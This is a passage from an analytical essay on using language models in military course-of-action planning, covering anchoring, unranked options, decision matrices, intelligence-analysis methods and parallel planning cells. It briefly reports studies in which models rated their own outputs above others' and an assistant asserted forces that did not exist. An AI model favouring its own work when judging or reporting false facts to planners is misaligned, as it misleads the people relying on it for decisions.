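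The model's list of options may also be incomplete. Four COAs for crossing the river may all be sound and still omit going round it. The planner could prompt the model to list the approaches it left out, but the output may include false reasons for omitting approaches that were never evaluated. As with a single draft, it is better to check the COAs against the higher headquarters' order.

### Whether the options differ

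Goecks and Waytowich scored their courses of action on total game reward, friendly losses and enemy losses. These measures don't show whether the options offered were different plans or variations on one plan.

Asking a model repeatedly for COAs, or asking another company's model, may add fewer new ideas than the number of drafts suggests. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues sampled many language models on other open-ended tasks and found strong repetition, both within a single model and between models. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers were built on either rivers or weaving. These were separate requests, whereas a model that writes all its options in one reply has the earlier ones in its context. Some similarity between COAs is also legitimate, because an order with real terrain and forces narrows the reasonable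 answers.

A staff can check a set for itself by listing the choices that define each plan. An invented set for the river crossing might look like this:

| Choice | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effort | Northern bridge | Northern bridge | Northern bridge |
| Supporting effort | None | Feint at the ford | Infantry crosses at the ford |
| Start | Dawn | Midnight | Dawn |
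| Enemy reserve | Stays in the south | Stays in the south | Stays in the south |

On average, two of these options differ on 42 percent of the choices, and they would probably look distinct in a briefing. Yet they agree on the main effort and the enemy reserve, which matter most. Counting differences is therefore misleading unless the staff first decides which ones matter. It could then ask the model for a COA in which the reserve moves north, or one that doesn't use the northern bridge. Requests like these should widen the set more reliably than a request for "diverse" options, but the staff needs to have done enough of its own analysis to know what to ask for.

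### Evidence instead of an answer

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed going further than leaving options unranked. Most decision aids recommend an answer and then give reasons for it. Miller calls this recommendation-driven support and argues that it makes people fixate on one possibility. He proposes hypothesis-driven support, or "evaluative AI", in which the machine gives evidence for and against each option and the person draws the conclusion. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) calls such support "pre-conclusive".

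Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three likely conditions out of seven without showing which is most likely. The doctor clicks on one and sees that the lesion's colour and scarring support it but its asymmetric shape counts against it. The doctor then checks the other two in the same way. He suggests that the tool might withhold its probabilities, because people could fixate on the highest number just as they do on a recommendation.

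This differs from a forced wait or a request button, which only delay the machine's answer. It also differs from the AI critic, which assesses one plan. For the river crossing, the model would have to list the points in favour of the ford as well as those against the bridge.

Miller intended the approach for important, infrequent decisions in which a person is accountable and has time to explore, and much military planning fits this description. He acknowledged that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and that the approach would probably take more effort.

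His paper contained no experiment, but later studies have tested the idea. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), 302 online participants judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) had 375 people in Germany estimate whether someone earned more than the median income. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people in Britain decided whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Only *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested professionals. In that study, 35 trauma clinicians decided, against a countdown, whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

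| Experiment | With a recommendation | With evidence or information only | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Followed 74% of wrong AI choices, rejected 18% of right ones | Matched 53% of wrong AI choices, departed from 24% of right ones | No difference |
| Kornowicz | Error score 0.17 | 0.19 when shown at once, 0.23 when shown on request; differences could be chance | 41 seconds with a recommendation, 56 and 52 without |
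| Benk and Miller | Same accuracy, but less evidence needed to say yes | Same accuracy, with a threshold close to that of people without AI | 29 seconds with a recommendation, 49 without |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | Odds of a correct decision 1.8 times those without AI | 1.26 times, which could be chance | No difference |

The error score uses the same squared gap between the forecast and the outcome as Green and Chen's scoring, but here lower is better. Always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

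Le and colleagues' result is the most favourable to Miller's idea. Overreliance fell by 21 points and underreliance rose by 7, and the error score improved slightly, from 0.29 to 0.27. But the AI was wrong about half of the houses by design, which favours any measure that makes people follow it less. If people's habits stayed the same, recommendations would still produce more correct answers once the AI was right more than about 76 percent of the time, even if everyone who departed from a wrong AI choice landed on the right price.

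When the evidence points one way, it works as a recommendation. People who never saw the AI's choice still matched it on 53 percent of the houses it got wrong, compared with about a third expected from guessing. Some of them probably made the same mistake on their own, but the evidence clearly steered others. In a follow-up in which participants explained their answers, the evidence shown for one house was all favourable to a medium price and strongly against a high one. Everyone who saw it chose medium, but the price was high.

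Kornowicz's experiment was closer to Miller's proposal, because people chose when to open the evidence for and against. Only 63 percent opened it in every round, although there were four rounds and good estimates earned a bonus. When participants later described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 of the person's characteristics, while those who could open the evidence mentioned 1.6. Evidence prepared by a machine may therefore narrow what people look at even when it comes without a verdict. The AI was no better than many of the participants, which limited how much any version could help.

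### How much evidence people demand

Benk and Miller looked for an effect that accuracy figures can hide. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells real cases from false ones (d′) from how much evidence they need before they say yes (c):

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real cases the person accepts, and F is the share of false cases they accept. Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 31 percent becomes about −0.5, 50 percent becomes 0, 69 percent becomes about 0.5, and 84 percent becomes about 1.

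Suppose two intelligence officers read reports and judge whether the enemy reserve is moving. The first recognises 69 percent of real moves and raises a false alarm in 31 percent of the other cases. The second recognises 84 percent of real moves but raises a false alarm in half of the other cases. Both have a d′ of 1, so they are equally good at telling the cases apart. The first officer's c is 0 and the second's is −0.5, which means the second needs less evidence to say that the reserve is moving.

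People without AI were strict, with a c of about 1.16. A recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Tools for exploring the evidence, without a recommendation, lowered it by 0.09, which could be due to chance. The tools and a recommendation together lowered it by 0.21, about as much as a recommendation alone. Letting planners explore alternatives may therefore do little to offset a recommendation that is already on the screen.

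The shift, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, isn't clearly harmful. People who started out so strict must have missed many real themes, and accuracy was about the same in every group. The gap between 0.19 and 0.09 is not much larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. For a staff, the shift matters when one kind of error does much more harm than the other, as when officers accept too readily that the enemy reserve will stay put.

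### Under time pressure

The trauma experiment is the closest of the four to headquarters work, because trained people made urgent decisions as information arrived. Its direct comparison between information with a recommendation and information alone was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.44, confidence interval 0.96 to 2.14), although the experiment appears at first to favour recommendations.

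The recommendation may also account for only part of the improvement in accuracy. It appeared when the spoken report on the patient ended, and most clinicians had settled on their final answers by then. Those earlier answers were right 64 percent of the time when a recommendation was to follow and 55 percent when none was, although the clinicians had seen the same kind of display in both cases. Some of that gap may come from how answers were classified, because wrong answers that clinicians corrected later counted as late answers. After a correct recommendation appeared, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 of 306 decisions.

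Twelve of the 35 participants said they ignored the recommendations, while 18 said they considered them. Participants had fewer worries about the information display, but one surgical resident pointed out that it could put "emphasis on the wrong piece of information". The same could happen in a COA brief that lists the bridge's load limit on its own line but mentions the riverbed only in a footnote.

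Two other results are more encouraging. In the mental health experiment, clinicians who saw descriptive flags avoided the bias that recommendations produced. Kornowicz also cites Cresswell and colleagues (2024), who found that people classified images more accurately when a system gave them a short set of likely answers. But an image has a correct label, and the set can be built to contain it most of the time, which no one can guarantee for a set of COAs.

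### The duty to recommend

Under the Army's Field Manual 5-0, the staff compares the COAs and recommends its preferred one to the commander. If the staff sections can't agree, the chief of staff or executive officer decides which to recommend. The commander may approve that COA, modify it or reject them all. When time is very short, the commander can direct the staff to develop only one COA. An unranked set of options from the model is then of little use because the commander has already anchored the staff, and the staff would do better to use the model to critique that COA.

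According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, staff members also make recommendations in their own fields during planning, well before the final briefing. In a division, as Harrell describes it, the plans working group helps develop COAs and the plans update brief supports their approval. The model's unranked options would belong in the working group, and the commander would expect a recommendation at the brief.

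Joint doctrine puts more weight on giving leaders at the highest levels a choice. The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* identified that combatant commands, which run operations for a region or function, were required to give the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Secretary of Defense multiple feasible options to decide on. Newer editions have replaced the 2017 one, but joint staffs still compare courses of action and recommend one to their own commander. The U.S. Army War College's teaching text, the *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026), doesn't relax that duty, because it offers planners ideas and leaves joint and service doctrine authoritative.

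The duty to recommend is well founded. An old Army principle, completed staff work, holds that an officer should bring the commander a worked-out solution to approve or reject, not a problem with several possible answers. The commander has less time than the staff and knows less of the detail. A recommendation also makes a named officer responsible for a judgment she has to defend. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, warns that agencies could lose the "chain of human accountability" if they automate too much. A staff that passed four machine-written COAs upward without comment would come close to losing it.

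Committing to an answer can also improve a staff's thinking. Miller cites Rudolph's (2003) study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. On that evidence, a staff that recommends the northern bridge and then tries hard to find flaws in its own plan may do better than one that keeps four COAs open until the last hour.

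The main argument for leaving the options unranked is that a ranking includes a value judgment. In the decoy example, option A is three hours faster than option B but results in twenty more casualties. Analysis alone cannot settle that choice, because it depends on what the commander is willing to risk and how much the higher headquarters needs the far bank by noon. Ranking A first treats the three hours as worth the additional casualties, a judgment nobody asked the model to make. Miller concedes that his own approach does not help people work out such values either, but it leaves the weighing to them.

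A ranking also leaves a record of which option the model put first. Some of the trauma clinicians feared that going against the AI could make colleagues distrust them or lead to legal trouble. A commander who overrules the model's first choice and then loses a battalion could face the same problems. If the model doesn't rank the options, the record shows no first choice for the commander to have overruled.

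### When the model lists and the staff ranks

Unranked AI options can be reconciled with the staff's duty to recommend, because doctrine places that duty on the staff and does not require their software to recommend an option. The model can supply options and evidence, and the staff can compare the options, choose one and sign the recommendation. The commander still gets finished staff work, with a named officer accountable for it.

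This compromise removes the model's stated preference, but the model still determines which options the staff considers. If every option assumes that the enemy reserve stays in the south, the staff can rank them carefully and still recommend a plan that fails when the reserve moves. The staff would have signed off on the ranking, but nobody would have taken responsibility for the options it ranked. The officer who presents the options should say which ones came from the model and what they have in common. At least one option in the comparison should come from planners who had not yet read the others.

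The duty to recommend also gives staff a reason to seek the AI recommendation that the measure withholds. A captain who must soon brief a preferred COA can ask the model to pick one and, within seconds, get an answer with reasons she can use in the briefing. Switching off recommendations in one planning tool won't prevent this if she also has access to a general chatbot. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that weighing evidence takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation, so the temptation will be strongest when the staff is tired.

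A ban on asking the model which COA it prefers would be hard to enforce and would lead staff to ask in secret. The staff could instead ask only after recording its own ranking and the reasons for it, including what would make it prefer its second choice. If the model then picks the same COA, the staff would still have reason to treat that agreement with some caution, since the model wrote the options and may favour the one it described best.

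## Decision matrices and structured comparison

A staff usually ranks COAs with a decision matrix, which appears to guard against anchoring because planners must judge every COA, including any written by a model, on the same criteria. Marine Corps University's *6-16 Rank Comparison*, part of an online planning course, states that a simple ranking matrix "minimizes perceptual bias and intuitive insight". The 2016 revision of the U.S. Army's *FM 6-0 Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) is more cautious, warning that the process may rest on highly subjective judgments. The Army has since moved its planning chapters to FM 5-0, as the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* announced, but the arithmetic behind the warning is the same in any edition.

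### How the scoring works

For each COA, the staff multiplies the score on every criterion by that criterion's weight and adds up the results:

S = Σ w × r

S is the COA's total, w is the weight of a criterion and r is the COA's score on it.

Suppose COA A crosses the river at the northern bridge, which is fast but exposed, and COA B uses the southern ford, which is slower but safer. The staff scores them from 1 to 3, with 3 as the best score:

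| Criterion | Weight | COA A | COA B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.4 | 3 | 1 |
| Protection | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Sustainment | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Surprise | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 2.1 | 1.9 |

A's total is 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.1, and B's is 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.9. If protection gets a weight of 0.4 and speed gets 0.3, B leads 2.1 to 1.9.

Sustainment and surprise don't affect the result, because both COAs score the same on them. A's total minus B's is 2 × (weight of speed − weight of protection), so A wins if speed weighs more than protection and loses if it weighs less. If the staff tried all 24 ways of assigning the same four weights to the criteria, A would win in 12 of them. The result is just as sensitive to the scores. Raising B's speed score from 1 to 2 lifts its total to 2.3, which is enough for B to win with the original weights.

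A planner who wants A can therefore put it ahead in the table the commander sees, without falsifying anything, by arguing that speed matters slightly more than protection. A planner who has anchored on the model's draft may do the same without realising it. The draft is a plan for a fast crossing, so after she has spent an hour with it, speed may seem to be the main point of the operation.

The Army manual's sample matrix uses ranks, with 1 as the best, so the lowest total wins. It compares two COAs on simplicity, maneuver, fires, civil control and mass, and gives maneuver and mass double weight. COA 2 wins, 10 to 11. With only two COAs, such a matrix works like a weighted vote in which each COA gets the weights of the criteria on which it ranks first. COA 2 wins that vote 4 to 3, but the two would tie if maneuver had the ordinary weight of 1.

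Some decision matrices favor the lowest total and others the highest, so a staff should check which convention a model's scores follow before copying them into its own table.

### Weights and throwaway options

The weighted vote also explains why Army Chemical Review (2016) warns against giving a criterion too much weight, a mistake it finds most common in matrices with three criteria or fewer. With three criteria and two COAs, a criterion with double weight can cancel out the other two, and one with triple weight outweighs them combined, so the result is the same as comparing the COAs on that criterion alone.

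In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025) recommends two to four criteria, preferably three. Brender, a retired major who has taught the military decision-making process (MDMP), also wants risks to the mission always to weigh more than risks to the force, and mentions two or three times the weight as options. A staff that followed this advice could easily let one risk settle the choice. He leaves the exact weights to the planner, whose preference for one course of action can then influence them.

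Ranks also don't show how much COAs differ. The U.S. Army's staff guide, *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), warns that simple scoring can make one gallon of fuel count as much as one casualty. One alternative it gives, relative value, assigns 0 points to the worst raw figure on each criterion and 100 to the best, and scores the rest proportionally in between. This helps with three or more COAs, but with only two, one still gets 0 and the other 100, whether they differ by one casualty or a hundred.

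Relative value has another weakness, because a COA's total depends on which other COAs are in the table. Take the earlier river-crossing figures, with time and casualties weighted equally. Option C is the decoy:

| Option | Hours | Casualties | Total without C | Total with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: northern bridge | 6 | 40 | 100 | 133 |
| B: southern ford | 9 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| C: bridge, later barrage | 7 | 50 | – | 67 |

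Adding C breaks the tie in A's favour. C's 50 casualties become the bottom of the scale, so A's 40 score 33 points instead of 0. Ranking the options, where lower is better, gives the same result. A and B tie at 3 without C, but with C included, A has 3 and B has 4. Unlike the decoy effect described earlier, this shift comes from the scoring method and would happen even if C did not change how people perceived the options.

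Weak options are common among the courses of action (COAs) that staffs compare. Brender writes that staffs are used to producing one directed COA "with two throwaways". He argues that even the COAs a commander rejects should be sound enough to become fallback plans or deceptions.

### Settling the criteria before the drafts arrive

Fixing the criteria and weights early makes it harder to choose them to suit a favoured COA. Under FM 6-0, the chief of staff or executive officer proposes the weights and the commander approves or adjusts them during mission analysis, before COA development begins. But the staff may still refine the criteria during COA development, and according to the manual, opinions about the weights often change once people examine the COAs closely.

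Some changes to the weights are justified. If the war game shows that the unit will run out of fuel on the far bank, sustainment deserves more weight. But the finished table doesn't show whether a weight was raised for that reason or because someone's favourite was losing. A staff could keep the original weights, calculate the totals with both sets, and record the reason for each change. If a course of action leads only under the new weights, the commander should hear the reason for the change before the total.

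NATO's *AJP-5* lists the commander's selection criteria and a complete course of action (COA) among the products a staff should prepare before wargaming. This order keeps the results of the war game from influencing the criteria, but a staff could still write the criteria after reading every COA.

Doctrine could treat mission analysis as a safe time to choose criteria because courses of action (COAs) did not usually exist yet. A planner with a language model can now have a COA within minutes of receiving the order, before anyone has proposed a criterion. A staff that uses a model should therefore save its criteria, their definitions and their weights before anyone asks the model for a COA.

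Without a definition, a criterion like "protection" could mean expected casualties or exposure to air attack, and the planner can pick whichever favours the bridge. The Army's staff guide includes a blank matrix with space for each criterion's definition and the raw data behind each score. It also advises reminding the commander of both during the briefing.

Brender offers a useful way to draw the criteria from the mission before any COA exists. During mission analysis, the staff lists what could stop the unit from succeeding and rates how likely and how serious each risk is. The worst risks later become the criteria. The disadvantage is that he accepts only measurable risks and tells planners to avoid things such as public sentiment or the enemy's resolve. He reasons that combat can affect these only indirectly, for instance by destroying equipment.

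### When the model fills in the table

A model that has already written a COA is a poor source of criteria for judging it. If planners ask it what matters in a river crossing, it may well list speed, tempo and surprise, which all favour its own plan for the bridge. Speed and tempo also overlap, so the plan would get credit twice for the same strength.

A model's scoring system can contain weights that no commander chose. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, criticises the measures used to evaluate COA-GPT's plans. The scoring system added 10 points for destroying an enemy unit or taking key terrain, and subtracted 10 if a friendly unit was lost or retreated. Trading one friendly unit for one enemy unit would therefore leave the score unchanged, however valuable either unit was.

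Such scores are reasonable for grading plans in a video game. Gallitelli worries that staffs will use similar ones for real operations, where the scores leave out civilian attitudes, the will to fight and long-term consequences. He compares them to the body counts of the Vietnam War. According to a history he cites, units inflated those counts, and only 2 percent of American commanders considered them an effective measure of success. He and Brender disagree about whether a planner should leave out what she can't count. The descriptive technique in the Army's staff guide avoids the problem by replacing scores with short statements of advantages and disadvantages. A staff could add a few such statements beneath the numerical table.

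Letting the model score the COAs is also risky. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models judging news summaries tended to rate their own above those written by people or other models. The effect may differ for military plans and newer models, but a staff shouldn't have the model that wrote one COA score it against the staff's own.

The facts behind a score can be wrong too. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, tested an assistant built on OpenAI models. Ten employees of the simulation company CAE, none with military experience, protected a site from intruders and other threats, with and without the assistant. Most of its suggestions seemed credible. But when someone asked about more armed units, it said they were available, although its instructions listed only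 one. It also placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water. Either mistake could lead to a wrong protection score in a matrix, and the total would not show the error.

The assistant didn't improve performance either. In the busier scenario, participants investigated 67 percent of threats with it and 84 percent without it, and resolved about 41 or 42 percent either way. They spent about a fifth of their time looking at its text, which left less for the map. A study of ten civilians doing a simple, fast-moving task is weak evidence about officers comparing COAs, but a staff that is short of time also has to divide its attention.

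Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes how officers at the Army's Command and General Staff College wargamed two COAs, with a language model deciding the outcome of each turn. For COA 1, they described every friendly action to the model in detail. The results consistently favoured the friendly side, and people often had to step in. For COA 2, they ran two copies of the model in parallel, giving one the same detailed format and the other only the main effort and key tasks. The officers found the results from the shorter prompt much more realistic.

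They had no real battle to check against, so "realistic" means that the results matched their expectations. Still, a staff that described its favourite in more detail than the alternatives could inflate the favourite's scores without meaning to. If a model helps with the war game, each COA should get a prompt of the same length and format.

The exercise also produced a good example of a model helping a staff to question a score. In the third turn, a friendly battalion attacked a larger defending force, and the model left the battalion at 75 percent of its strength and the enemy at 40. The officers thought this too optimistic. When they asked why, the model cited the full air and artillery support that the plan gave the battalion. They had been assuming that this support would have only a marginal effect. They ran the turn again with different assumptions:

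| Air support | Artillery | Friendly strength left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The article concludes that the model's logic was sound. More precisely, the reruns showed how much the result depended on the support, and the officers still had to judge how well that support would work on the day.

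A matrix can benefit from the same treatment. COA A's score of 3 for speed depends on the enemy reserve staying in the south. If the reserve reaches the bridge first, the score might fall to 1, which would lower A's total to 1.3, below B's 1.9. Staffs following FM 6-0 already compare COAs against both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy actions, so they could fill in one matrix for each. Recalculating totals is also easy to automate. An early decision aid for division commanders, run on an IBM 5100 desktop computer, scored COAs on 24 factors and tested how much the result depended on the scores and weights.

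### Lessons from intelligence analysts

The best-tested method similar to the decision matrix is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst should prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. ACH is supposed to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

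*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just been trained in ACH with colleagues from the same cohort who had not. Both groups estimated the probabilities that a person belonged to each of four tribes. Those using ACH were better at judging which information was useful, but their estimates were slightly less accurate and less consistent with one another.

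In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined how the 50 analysts in the same experiment reached their answers. The trained analysts did not follow all the steps of ACH. The evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the trained analysts were less likely to use base rates (how common each tribe was).

The neglect of base rates is partly built into the method. Dhami and colleagues point out that ACH can depart from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities, when some explanations are much more likely than others to begin with. Suppose that experience gives a 10 percent chance that the enemy reserve will move north. A scout then reports vehicles heading north, which happens 40 percent of the time when the reserve is moving and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. The probability that it is moving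 is now:

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.31

The reserve is still probably staying put. But an analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) table with only this report in it would point to "moving", because it would have one item against "staying" and none against "moving".

Other tests of ACH also found no benefit. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) reports a test in which 227 people judged cases with sources of varying reliability, and those using ACH did no better than those using no technique. Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. The finding about order is more relevant here, because anchoring on a draft also depends on what people read first.

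An earlier experiment by Paul Lehner and colleagues in 2008 was somewhat more favourable to ACH. Participants showed confirmation bias whether or not they had professional experience of intelligence analysis, but ACH reduced it only in those who did not.

The layout of the table may affect confirmation bias. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 people the same information in different formats. A table with explanations in rows and evidence in columns reduced confirmation bias, while the standard ACH layout, with evidence in rows and explanations in columns, did not. FM 6-0's sample matrix puts the COAs in rows, and the newer staff guide puts them in columns. These results are too little evidence for redesigning the form, though trying both layouts in an exercise would take little effort. In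 a second study, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias, so some staffs may have less of it to correct than the critics of human judgment suppose.

These experiments cast doubt on the idea that filling in a matrix makes people think more objectively. However, participants were judging what was true, while a decision matrix also has to reflect what the commander values. None of them were given an AI draft to anchor on.

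Mandel and colleagues had much more success with simple statistics. When they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then combined the analysts' answers, the average error fell by 61 percent. A staff can use part of this method by having several officers score the COAs separately and averaging their scores. Wide disagreement over the score in one cell is also worth discussing, since the officers may be working from different assumptions.

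### Arguing against the anchor

There is better evidence for considering the opposite, which means thinking of reasons an anchor might be wrong. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tested this in 2000 on about 60 German car experts, who estimated the value of a used car. The experimenter first mentioned a price of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. Experts who heard the high price gave estimates about 1,000 marks above those who heard the low one, a difference of nearly half the gap between the two prices. When the experimenter also asked for reasons the price might be wrong, the difference shrank to about 350 marks.

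This is a large effect among people who knew the subject. The method also differs from the cognitive forcing training that failed in medicine, because the question concerned one particular number, and the experts had the car in front of them and knew enough to answer. A planner is in a similar position when she asks why the model's estimate of 80 truckloads might be too high, but she may be less able to say why the enemy reserve would not stay in the south.

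Asking for too many reasons against a score can backfire. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been predictable. They struggled to think of ten and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were unlikely. One or two reasons against each important score are probably enough.

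### Keeping the overall verdict until last

In the mediating assessments protocol, which Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed in 2019, a group first decides which aspects of a choice to assess. It then assesses each aspect from the facts, as independently of the others as possible. The group discusses the choice as a whole only after completing all the assessments. It can then decide intuitively instead of adding up scores.

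The idea goes back to Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in the 1950s. He had interviewers rate recruits on six traits, one at a time, before giving an overall impression. The combined ratings predicted performance much better than the old free-form interviews, and the final impression did about as well as the ratings. Later research on hiring supports the general approach. Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that structured interview scores correlate at 0.42 with job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones.

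Hiring gives useful feedback, because employers see how their recruits turn out. There is much less direct evidence for the protocol in one-off strategic choices, and the original argument for using it there relied largely on an analogy with interviews.

Under the protocol, a staff's engineers would assess the crossing sites, its logisticians supply and its intelligence section the enemy's response, each without seeing the others' scores. Nobody would say which COA they preferred until the table was full. An AI draft reverses this order by presenting a complete answer before the reasons for it. The sections can score at the same time, so the main added difficulty is keeping quiet about a favourite.

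### Which parts of the matrix reduce anchoring

| Part of the matrix | Effect on anchoring | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and weights saved before any COA exists | Probably reduces it, by making them harder to fit to a favourite | The arithmetic above |
| Separate scoring by several officers | Probably reduces it if they score before talking | Gains from combining judgments, interview research |
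| A reason against each important score | Reduces it for numerical estimates | The car experiment |
| Filling in the cells | Little or no effect | Tests of ACH |
| Weighted total | Only records it | The arithmetic above |
| Weights revised after the scoring | Can hide it | The arithmetic above |

FM 6-0 similarly advises that comparing COAs criterion by criterion is probably more useful than comparing summed ranks. For COAs A and B, the staff would tell the commander that the bridge is faster and the ford is safer. The commander can then decide between them without relying on a weight that someone else chose in advance. The staff still has to recommend one, but it can defend its choice in terms of speed and safety.

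Hardly any direct evidence supports comparing a human proposal with an AI's in this way. The GPT-4 trial with doctors came closest, because the model set out where its analysis and the doctor's differed. But the trial had no human-first group without that comparison, so it can't show what the comparison added. A school could test the method by giving student staffs the same two COAs, one of them from a model. In some cases, the model's COA would contain a planted flaw. Half the staffs would score the COAs separately on criteria saved beforehand, while the rest would simply discuss them.

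## Parallel planning cells without the model

Comparing a staff's course of action (COA) with a model's is useful only if the staff developed its COA independently. Human-first sequencing tries to ensure this by making planners write their own COA before they read the model's. With a parallel cell, one planning group works with the model while a second works on the same problem without seeing the model's work or the first group's. The headquarters compares the results before the commander decides.

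A parallel cell that plans without the model guards against a whole team making the same mistake. In the War College game that Wilcox and Metcalf describe, the entire team had the same flawed draft in front of it, so nobody was in a good position to question it.

### Setting up the cells

Each cell needs its own planners for operations, intelligence, fires, engineering and logistics. The headquarters should pair officers by speciality and experience, then toss a coin to decide which of each pair gets the model. If it asks for volunteers instead, enthusiasts will probably choose the cell with the model and sceptics will choose the one without it, so differences between the plans will partly reflect who wrote them. Swapping roles at the next exercise lets everyone practise planning with and without the model.

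The cells also need separate rooms and folders. Chapa and Cantu found that the Marine students often turned to one another instead of the model to settle a question. An officer without access to the model would therefore pick up its ideas from teammates who had used it.

Both cells should start from the same facts and limits but interpret them separately:

| Both cells receive | Each cell produces its own |
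|---|---|
| The higher headquarters' order and the commander's initial guidance | Statement of the problem |
| Original intelligence reports and maps | Assumptions, including what the enemy will do |
| Available forces, supplies and time, and legal limits | Running estimates |
| Criteria for judging COAs and a common template | COAs |

The intelligence summary needs the most care. If the intelligence section wrote it with a model, the second cell is indirectly using the model too. The commander's guidance can have a similar effect. If the commander has already mentioned the northern bridge, both cells will probably start there.

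The cells should stop editing their COAs at the end of COA development. The chief of staff can then read both lists of assumptions, without showing them to the cells, and use the war game to test the assumptions that differ. The cells first see each other's work at COA comparison. Sharing it earlier lets one cell's ideas spread to the other, and sharing it much later leaves no time to change the plan.

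The chief of staff or executive officer can arbitrate, as in any other disagreement over which COA to recommend, provided that officer has not led one of the cells. Merging the plans may produce one that is worse than either. The mean of two fuel estimates may be better than either estimate, but a force that sends half its tanks over the bridge and half through the ford may be too weak in both places.

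### What independence is worth

Suppose that the riverbed at the ford is too soft for tanks, and that each cell has a 0.3 probability of missing this. If their misses are independent, both cells miss it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the time. If their misses are correlated, the probability is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is each cell's probability of missing the flaw, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the cells always miss the same things. With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.8, the probability that both cells miss the flaw is 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 26 percent.

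| Correlation between misses | Both cells miss the flaw | Improvement on one cell's 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 21 points |
| 0.2 | 13% | 17 points |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10 points |
| 0.8 | 26% | 4 points |
| 1 | 30% | None |

At 0.8, the second cell gives only a fifth of the protection that an independent one would.

The formula assumes that both cells are equally likely to miss the flaw, and that the headquarters acts whenever either cell finds it. The second assumption is optimistic, since the red team at Central Command found flaws that planners then left in place. No one has measured ρ for planning staffs.

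The example also assumes that adding a cell doesn't weaken the original one. If a headquarters splits its existing staff in two, each cell will have fewer people to spot the flaw. If each half misses it 40 percent of the time and their misses are independent, both miss it 16 percent of the time. But if the correlation between their misses is above about 0.58, both miss it more often than the undivided staff, which missed it 30 percent of the time.

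Adding planning cells does not make up for a lack of difference between them. *Odds Law* (2026) treats a correlated group of voters as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones, where n is the size of the group and γ is the correlation between its members. At a correlation of 0.5, two cells are equivalent to 1.33 independent cells and three are equivalent to 1.5, and adding more never raises the total above two.

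Agreement is also less reassuring when advisers tend to make the same errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70 percent of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million cases, but with a correlation of 0.5, all 14 were wrong in about 1.5 percent of cases.

The cell without the model can be useful even if it is weaker than the cell with it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) explains that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger one who makes the same errors they do.

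### How shared advice makes people alike

Researchers worried about this kind of convergence before language models existed. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich estimate facts about Switzerland, such as its crime figures, five times each. Among students who saw other people's estimates between rounds, the estimates became more similar and the students became more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate.

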